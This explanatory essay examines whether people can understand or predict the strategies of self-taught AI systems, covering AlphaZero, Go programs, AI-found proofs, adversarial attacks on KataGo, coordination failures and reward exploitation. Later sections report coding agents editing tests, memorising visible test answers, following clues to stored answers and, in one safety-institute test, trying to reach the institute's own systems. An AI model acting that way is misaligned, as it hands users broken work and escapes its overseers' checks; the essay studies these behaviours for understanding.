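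## Whether people can understand solutions they would not have found

Someone may be able to follow a solution they could never have found, yet still fail to foresee the next one. A chess student can miss a queen sacrifice, understand it when a coach plays out the moves, and miss a similar one the next day. People who say they understand a surprising move usually mean only that they can follow it, but predicting a system's strategy takes foresight.

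### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's play should be easier to follow if its network represents chess in terms people already use. The researchers behind *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* tested this by scoring about 100,000 positions from human games for familiar concepts, such as the safety of the king or whether a player still has both bishops. They then checked whether a simple formula could recover each score from the activity in one layer of the network:

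predicted score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Each z is the activity of one unit in the layer, and the researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b. A formula this simple can't work out king safety from scratch, so it succeeds only if the network has already done most of the calculation. The formula did poorly on an untrained network. For many concepts it began to do well after about 32,000 of the million training steps, although AlphaZero had not been trained on any human games.

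AlphaZero also came to value the pieces much as people do, and it learned those values before king safety and mobility. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, saw the same order when he compared games between early and later versions, before seeing the other results.

The match with human concepts is incomplete, and finding a concept in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose moves. For most concepts, the formula for recovering them stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 layers, and the researchers could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of material, the value of the pieces on the board, became harder to recover from those layers.

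Understanding the game and the training method isn't always enough to predict which move an agent will prefer, either. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. In four training runs of AlphaZero that differed only in their random starting point, two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85%. An observer would have had to look at the particular network to know which reply it preferred.

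### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people lack. They represented each concept as a direction in the network, meaning a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer. Multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept.

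To find these directions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for a direction that used as few units as possible and satisfied this condition at every step:

score along the preferred line ≥ score along the rejected line

Suppose a layer has two units. Their activity is (3, 1) and then (4, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) counts only the first unit, so the preferred line scores 3 and then 4, while the rejected line scores 1 and then 2. Because the preferred line scores higher at both steps, this direction could represent what led AlphaZero to prefer it. The direction (0, 1) fails because at the second step the preferred line scores 1 and the rejected line scores 3. When a concept is something to avoid, the preferred line must score lower than the rejected one.

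This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless or already familiar. The researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing it. They trained that version on some of these positions, tested it on others, and checked whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

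To test for novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than one candidate in 50 survived both filters. A concept that passes the novelty test is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, but a grandmaster could still know it and rarely get the chance to use it.

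Four leading grandmasters (Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

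| Grandmaster | Right before teaching | Right after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The second set of puzzles was new, so it tested whether the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero's moves. After a short course of examples, they predicted the move nearly twice as often as before, though they still missed more than half the time.

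Schut and colleagues acknowledge that, with four players, the result is only a proof of concept. If the puzzles were independent and teaching had no effect, a gap this large would arise about one time in 50, but puzzles solved by the same person aren't independent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves in general. The researchers had kept only concepts that another network could learn, so we can infer little from the result about how teachable the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge is.

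One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, this let White give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but using the first to prepare the second so far in advance was unfamiliar. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

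*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, includes more of the players' comments. In the second test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. One player found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but missed part of the plan behind it. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the player rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could try to hold on to extra material, while AlphaZero gave more weight to space. Judging players only by whether they chose AlphaZero's move can therefore overstate or understate how well they understand a concept.

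Schut and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero and people handle winning positions differently. AlphaZero's training didn't reward quick wins, so it sometimes chose slow ones. People tire and make mistakes, so they tend to simplify when they are ahead. Someone who knew this could expect AlphaZero to keep a winning position complicated for longer than a person would, even without knowing which moves it would play.

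### What Go players learned from programs

Go provides a much larger test, because professionals have studied with superhuman programs for years. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each one with KataGo, a superhuman Go program:

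decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives its own move a 54% chance of winning and the player's move 51%, the player scores 97. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

Players also left known sequences of moves earlier. A move counted as novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the database contained. Before 2016, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, so novel moves still scored lower on average, but only by about 0.09 points.

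Shin and colleagues tested whether players had merely copied the programs' openings without understanding them. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other moves improved too. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21. Players also made better moves just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would not have helped.

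These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, but a player can still use a memorised corner sequence even when the full board position is new. A player who remembers a program's second-choice move would also improve without matching its first choice.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* argues that players have improved only before move 60 and play the later, decisive part of the game no better than they did. If so, players may have memorised good openings without learning to judge the positions that follow. Or opening ideas may just be easier to learn. Another commenter points out that a move can seem obvious in hindsight to someone who couldn't have come up with it.

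Some evidence goes beyond the opening. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to measure how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another, by estimating how a stone in one place changes who will control the others. Over the first 200 moves, professionals since 2016 have kept more of the board unsettled and connected than those of 2000 to 2015, which brings them closer to the programs. This shows a change in style but doesn't prove that they play better. The change began after 2008, well before AlphaGo, and people still make more errors as the fighting builds up, while the programs seem not to.

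Go players seem to learn more from using a program than from seeing its best-known games. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, reports that the quality of professional moves stayed fairly stable until a free program came out in 2017, the year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly while their peers did. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it played, whereas a player with a free program can try a different move and see the reply.

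Even so, the best players can't reliably predict the programs' moves. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, chooses the same move as AI a little over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Some of his other moves are probably about as good, so this figure is a better guide to how well he could predict a program's moves than to how well he plays.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

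In July 2026, Shin won two of three games against KataGo. He had a two-stone handicap in every game, so he started with two black stones on the board and KataGo moved next.

| Game | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two stones | KataGo won |
| 2 | Two stones | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | Two stones | Shin won by 11.5 points |

*Shin Jin-seo Beats Go AI KataGo in Comeback Win* (Kang, 2026), a Korean report, attributes Shin's heavy loss in the first game to an unexpected early move by KataGo. Shin won the second game, which took 290 moves and nearly five hours. Another Korean report, *Shin Jin-seo, 'Representative of Humanity', Overcomes AI with Two Stones* (Cheon, 2026), says this was the first official win by any professional against KataGo.

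The match shows that the best human player can hold a two-stone lead against a top program for a whole game, including the complicated middle, where nobody can rely on memorised openings. It doesn't show how much of that ability Shin owes to studying with AI, because nobody has a comparable match from before 2016. There is still a large gap between Shin and KataGo, which won once despite the handicap. The ratings suggest that a person would have almost no chance without a handicap. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 and notes that no person has passed 3,900. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,285 points lower should win about one game in 1,600. This figure is rough because AlphaGo Zero earned its rating against other programs.

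### Proofs that nobody has read

A chess player can replay a surprising line in a few minutes, but some of the mathematical results of 2026 are far too long to follow that quickly. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that many considered the most important open problem in mathematics. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. AlphaProof also uses this formal language, which lets a program check every step.

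Within a day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that mathematicians had run it through several checkers so that a bug in one would not matter. The hypothesis is therefore true, but the check doesn't explain why. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

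A much smaller problem shows how a proof can establish a fact without explaining it. Suppose someone wants to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number from 1 to 1,000. They could work out all 1,000 cases, or they could notice that n² + n equals n × (n + 1) and that one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even. A checker would accept either proof, but only the second explains why the result is always even. It also takes just one line and covers every whole number above 1,000.

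A very long proof might consist mostly of separate cases like these, combine known tools in a new way, or depend on a new idea. Buzzard's remark suggests that mathematicians couldn't yet tell which of these describes the Riemann proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge jokingly gave the length of the written version as more than 250,000 pages, then corrected it to 60,000. Reading that many at 20 pages a day would take more than eight years. The length doesn't show which kind of proof it is, because much of it may be padding, and Alpöge himself said, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

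OpenAI's proof about fluid flow, released in September, raises the same difficulty. It settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, carried a million-dollar prize. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe a heated dispute over how much of the result came from human mathematicians and how much from AI. If people's earlier work supplied most of the tools, the proof would look more like a new combination of existing tools than a new idea. In November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same problem. Their result shows that further progress was possible within weeks, but not that anyone had understood OpenAI's argument.

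De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight, so a text that nobody can follow isn't a proof. This seems too strict, since the checked code does establish that the hypothesis is true, which mathematicians had wanted to know for more than a century. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than to know whether a claim is true. If they know only that a checker accepted a proof, they can rely on the result but have little basis for predicting the next one. Understanding the method behind the proof would also let them guess which other problems it might solve.

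### Unfamiliar and beyond understanding

None of these cases establishes that a self-taught system has found something people can't understand. In chess, grandmasters could explain AlphaZero's strange moves in ordinary terms after seeing about a dozen moves of analysis. In Go, professionals adopted moves that earlier generations would have rejected. The mathematician Kit Yates suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' equivalent of move 37. The proof resembles move 37 more in how surprising it was than in how hard it is to understand, because move 37 was a single stone whose purpose experts could study on the board.

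The known obstacles to understanding the proofs are their length and the lack of an explanation. A long, unexplained proof could contain an idea that is hard to grasp, but it could equally be a fairly ordinary argument that nobody has tidied up. The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that his field should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding its best proof. The Lean code may help with this, because a mathematician can weaken an assumption and see which steps stop working, much as a Go player can try another move and see how a program replies.

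Digesting the proof would also show what kind of solution the AI had found. If mathematicians can cut the 60,000 pages to a few hundred and recognise every tool, the proof was unfamiliar mainly because of its presentation. If the short version depends on a concept nobody had used before, the proof contains a new idea, but one people can learn. The case for a solution beyond human understanding would be strongest if long and serious efforts, including some with AI's help, failed to produce any version a person could follow. By early December 2026, mathematicians had had the Riemann proof for about two weeks.

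## Where self-taught strategies fail or exploit the score

Shin Jin-seo had two extra stones when he beat KataGo in July 2026. About three years earlier, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, gave a KataGo bot nine extra stones and still won. A professional given nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine. Shin is the stronger player, but Pelrine was using a weakness that another program had found and that KataGo's results against ordinary opponents had not revealed.

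Average results can mislead in other ways. A program may score almost perfectly with copies of itself but fail with any other partner, and a coding agent may pass every test without writing a working program.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. Its training was like AlphaZero's, except that it played a fixed copy of KataGo instead of copies of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its results improved.

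The first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points under the rules for computer Go, then passed as well, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the corrected KataGo, found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's own groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A person would normally see the danger and save the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

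| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 games |

The first two rows are for the corrected KataGo and the last two for the original. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Looking further ahead made the attack less reliable but didn't stop it.

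The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games from *Human games*, the project's collection of game records. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent a circle like this or the one in rock-paper-scissors.

Pelrine, who also worked on the study, learned the attack from the adversary's games and carried it out without a computer's help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. Others have since used the attack by hand on several other leading Go programs. People can therefore understand the strategy easily, even though it took a program to find it.

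### Why self-play left the weakness in place

A self-play program learns only from positions that come up in its own games. A ring is in danger only if the opponent tries to capture it, and in self-play the opponent is a copy of the program that also treats the ring as safe. Suppose a large ring forms in one game in 1,000, and the copy happens to capture one ring in 1,000. In a million games, about 1,000 would then have a large ring, and the ring would be captured in only about one of them. The other 999 would seem to confirm that rings are safe.

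Another possible cause was the type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so it might misjudge a long chain of stones. To test this, Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly, but the new program had the same weakness (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They suggest self-play as the likely remaining cause, since an opponent with identical judgement gives a program little incentive to explore, but they didn't test this directly.

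People could have predicted that KataGo had some blind spot, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as large as Go, but the ring was much harder to predict. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. This is also a reason to be cautious about Ataraxos, the Stratego program, because a program trained to beat it might find a weakness that its human opponents missed.

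### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023, even though that version used only 32 visits a move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits a move.

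Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was a longer run of this practice. In the second, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, so that the defender met a series of new attacks. The third was the vision transformer. The table shows how each defended program did against a newly trained adversary.

| Defence | Search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
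| Practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The nine-round defender nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against. But another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits a move. The adversary won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits, so the defence made the program harder to exploit. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

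The new rings differed from the old in their size, their position and the stones inside them. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the versions about equally well, but the defended programs seem to have learned particular shapes instead of the general danger. By 2023, an observer could have predicted that the next successful attack would probably use a ring, though not which ring. One new attack did not use a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from taking stones back. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

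Similar weaknesses appear in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes card-game programs that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The result comes from only one training run per program, but it supports the lesson from Go that a head-to-head score is a poor measure of worst-case performance. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removed chosen actions from self-play agents in small games such as simplified poker, and the agents didn't recover with more training. This test is harsher than the one in Go because the attacker changes what the agent is allowed to do.

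### Nim

KataGo's practice games rarely exposed its mistake about rings. In Nim, a program can fail even on positions that come up often. Two players start with several heaps of counters and take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

Mathematicians have had a complete solution since 1901. It starts by writing the size of each heap in binary, as a sum of ones, twos, fours and so on. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, this gives:

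| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s in the column | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every column has an even number of 1s, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. Here only the twos column is odd. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, and every column is then even. The other 11 legal moves all lose.

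Neural networks find it hard to learn parity, which is whether a number is odd or even, because knowing part of the input usually doesn't help predict the answer. Suppose a game has three heaps that each hold one counter or none, and the player to move wins if the total is odd. Someone who sees only that the first two heaps are full can't tell who is winning, because the result depends on the third. Training improves a network in small steps by strengthening whatever predicts the result slightly better than chance. In Go, a lead in one corner is such a predictor, because it makes a win somewhat more likely. In the heap game, no single heap predicts the result, because each is full in two of the four winning arrangements and two of the four losing ones.

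In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and larger boards added heaps of 11 and 13. They measured how often the network correctly identified the winning player.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

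With seven heaps, the network's suggested moves were also hardly better than random. Early self-play makes the problem worse, because a player in a winning position often blunders and loses, and training then labels the position as losing. Even so, an observer who saw only the seven-heap program's rating against its earlier versions would have thought the program was learning the game, because the rating rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

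Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every position. Suppose a game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of two. After that, every move removes one counter, so neither player can change the result. A program that memorised this first move would win every game and be a champion without learning anything about parity.

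Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves in a game against Stockfish. It still couldn't find the checkmate after examining more than a million positions, though a conventional chess engine would have found it almost at once.

The Nim result has limits because the network was small, with a single main layer of 128 units, and the search used at most 100 simulations a move. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, an online demonstration, describes a network that is also given the previous position and can learn a simpler rule based on what has just changed. The failure therefore applies to one way of designing such a program. Still, Zhou and Riis predicted it from what was known about networks and parity. It is also an exception to the tendency of people and programs to find the same strategies in small games, although most casual players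 never find the solution to Nim either.

### Signals that only copies understand

Cooperative games require players to understand their partners, unlike Go or Nim, where a player can win without understanding its opponent. A program that has practised only with copies of itself may be unable to interpret the actions of other partners.

Hanabi is a card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. The team tries to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can give only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, so good teams give the hints extra meanings. A hint about red cards might also mean "play your newest card". Any code works as well as any other if both partners use it, so copies of an agent that train together keep whichever code they happen to develop first.

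Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to show how self-taught strategies can fail with unfamiliar partners. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever. They score 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Copies that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But if two separately trained players have each settled on one of the nine at random, they match only one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. Strangers would do better to pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

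The same thing happened in Hanabi. A leading self-play program scored about 24 points with the partner it had trained with, but only about 2.5 with partners from separate runs of the same training method. It scored about 9 with people, while a version trained not to rely on arbitrary codes scored about 16 with them. The human test had only 20 players, but the drop from 24 to 2.5 is too large to be luck.

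The problem also occurs in games without hints, such as Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to fill pots, collect plates and serve soup without getting in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained with copies of themselves worked very well together but much less well with people. Such an agent expects its partner to move as a copy would, so it may wait for a handover that never comes or block the person's route. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people.

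Anyone who notices that several codes would work equally well can predict that separately trained partners will fail to coordinate, but can't predict from that alone which code a pair will use. AlphaZero's training runs also settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez, but a chess player doesn't need to coordinate with its opponent. In Hanabi, an observer would have to study each pair separately, and couldn't tell from a pair's high score that it was using a private code.

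### Hide-and-seek

A system can also exploit its reward. In an early example from OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in rooms with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). Hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see them, and seekers earned one when they could see a hider.

Over hundreds of millions of games, each team learned to counter the other. The hiders built shelters out of boxes, the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps before the seekers could use them. A person might have done the same up to that point. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The designers hadn't intended this, but the simulator let an agent keep moving while it held on to the box beneath it. The hiders eventually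 responded by locking the boxes too.

An observer who knew the seekers' goal could have predicted that they would look for a way over the walls. The observer would also have needed to notice a quirk in the simulator that its designers had missed to predict that the seekers would ride boxes.

### How often coding agents exploit tests

A coding agent is often rewarded for passing tests, which gives it similar opportunities to exploit the score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents do this by changing the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. The agents are told to follow the description, so they can pass only by breaking their instructions, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that gives special answers to them.

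GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects in which one expected test result was wrong, but only 2.9% of short self-contained problems with the same kind of flaw. On another version of the short problems, its pass rate fell from 92% to 1% when the researchers replaced a loose instruction with one to stop and report any flawed test. On the real software tasks with contradictory tests, letting GPT-5 hand the problem to a person cut its pass rate from 54% to 9%.

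These rates don't show how often agents exploit tests in normal work, because honest work couldn't succeed on these tasks. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used 30 tasks that agents could complete honestly, from a small data parser to a whole operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the description required. The main measure was:

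gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Large gaps were more common on larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code, produced 2,900 lines that mostly stored the answers to the visible tests.

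Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a reward exploit, which seems too broad because an agent that tried to connect the features and made mistakes would have the same gap as one that had memorised the answers. Either way, the user gets a program that passes the visible tests but doesn't work.

Later models still exploit tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did so at a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20% when the instructions discouraged it. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%.

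### Whether one result predicts another

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of current agents. It tested nine agents on difficult assignments in ten areas and left an opportunity to cheat in most of them, such as a clue to where the answers were stored. Finding the clue was not penalized, but following it to the answers counted as cheating. The table shows the rates for five of the agents in three areas, along with the average across all ten areas.

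| Agent | Software | Office work | Board games | All ten areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 55% | 25% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 82% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 55% | 100% | 78% |

In the software tasks, cheating meant looking for an existing fix instead of writing one. GPT-6 Sol never cheated on these tasks but cheated on every office task, so tests on software tasks alone would not have revealed this behavior. The software used to run a model also affects how often it cheats. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time with Meta's own software and 97% of the time with a general-purpose alternative. The tasks were designed to include ways to cheat, so the rates are more useful for comparing agents and settings than for estimating how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

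A model's general ability also doesn't predict how often it exploits a reward. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally exploited tests more often, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, cheated less than several current models, partly because they found fewer of the clues. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that exploit rates fell as Anthropic's models improved, but notes that the exploits may only have moved to harder tasks.

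*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found no clear relationship between ability and cheating. In the institute's tests, models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules, and every model it checked sometimes broke the rules. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When a set-up mistake made one test impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

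A transcript doesn't always help an observer predict an exploit. AISI found that models often broke the rules without discussing it in their written reasoning. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein as a test of its ability. It wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next action.

Developers can foresee that some agents will exploit an imperfect test, and can measure roughly how often a given agent does so on a given kind of task. They can sometimes predict the method too. When Claude models exploited the contradictory tests in real software projects, they edited the tests at least 79% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. But few people would have predicted that an agent given a puzzle with a broken set-up would try to get into the institute's systems.

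### Whether people do the same

People have blind spots and exploit rules too. Go professionals overlooked good moves until AlphaGo played them, and poker professionals dismissed very large bets as a beginner's mistake. At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified four badminton pairs for trying to lose matches so they would face easier opponents later. Bridge partners use agreed signals that mean nothing to an outsider, although the rules require them to explain the signals to their opponents.

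The comparison is fair for the kinds of failure, and long experience with people is one reason observers can foresee those kinds in machines. That experience is less helpful for predicting particular cases. An organiser can guess that a team might lose on purpose by imagining being in the players' place, but someone who did the same with KataGo would wrongly expect such a strong player to see a ring closing around its stones.

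Human players also differ in their weaknesses, and a player who loses a large ring will probably watch for the next one. But every copy of a program has the same weakness until someone retrains or changes it. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 1,048 games in a row against KataGo playing without search, and KataGo did not adapt between games.

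## What predicting an agent's strategy would require

Observers can run identical copies of an agent repeatedly, which is impossible with a person. They can also read its transcripts or fit a statistical model to its past results, and developers can train it to stay close to human behaviour. If the result can be checked reliably, predicting the strategy may be unnecessary.

### Running the agent many times

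The formula behind pass@k also gives the chance of seeing a strategy at least once in a given number of runs. If a strategy appears on average once in 10,000 runs, a developer who runs 100 tests has a 1% chance of seeing it, but there is a 63% chance that it will appear at least once when users run the agent 10,000 times.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of a strategy that never appears in n runs. The limit is the rate that would leave a 5% chance of no sightings, which is about 3/n. After 100 runs without a sighting, a developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a sighting. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run of ARC-AGI-3 cost 315 dollars per game, and at that price 30,000 runs of a single game would cost more than nine million dollars.

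The limit also holds only if conditions stay the same, and even small changes can matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each averaged only 86%.

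If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% all four times, so repeating a question hardly ever changed the result. Varying the question revealed more, since the model's score for whole sets of variants was 92.4%. A developer with a limited budget would therefore learn more about this model by testing it on many slightly different tasks than by running one task many times.

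A model's failure on one variant only weakly predicted its failure on the others, but different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one spatial reasoning set, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants together produced only 11 wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so these failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

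Agents vary more from run to run than models that answer single questions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5 attempt everyday computer tasks ten times each. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. On roughly four tasks in ten, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a single run could not show whether the next would succeed.

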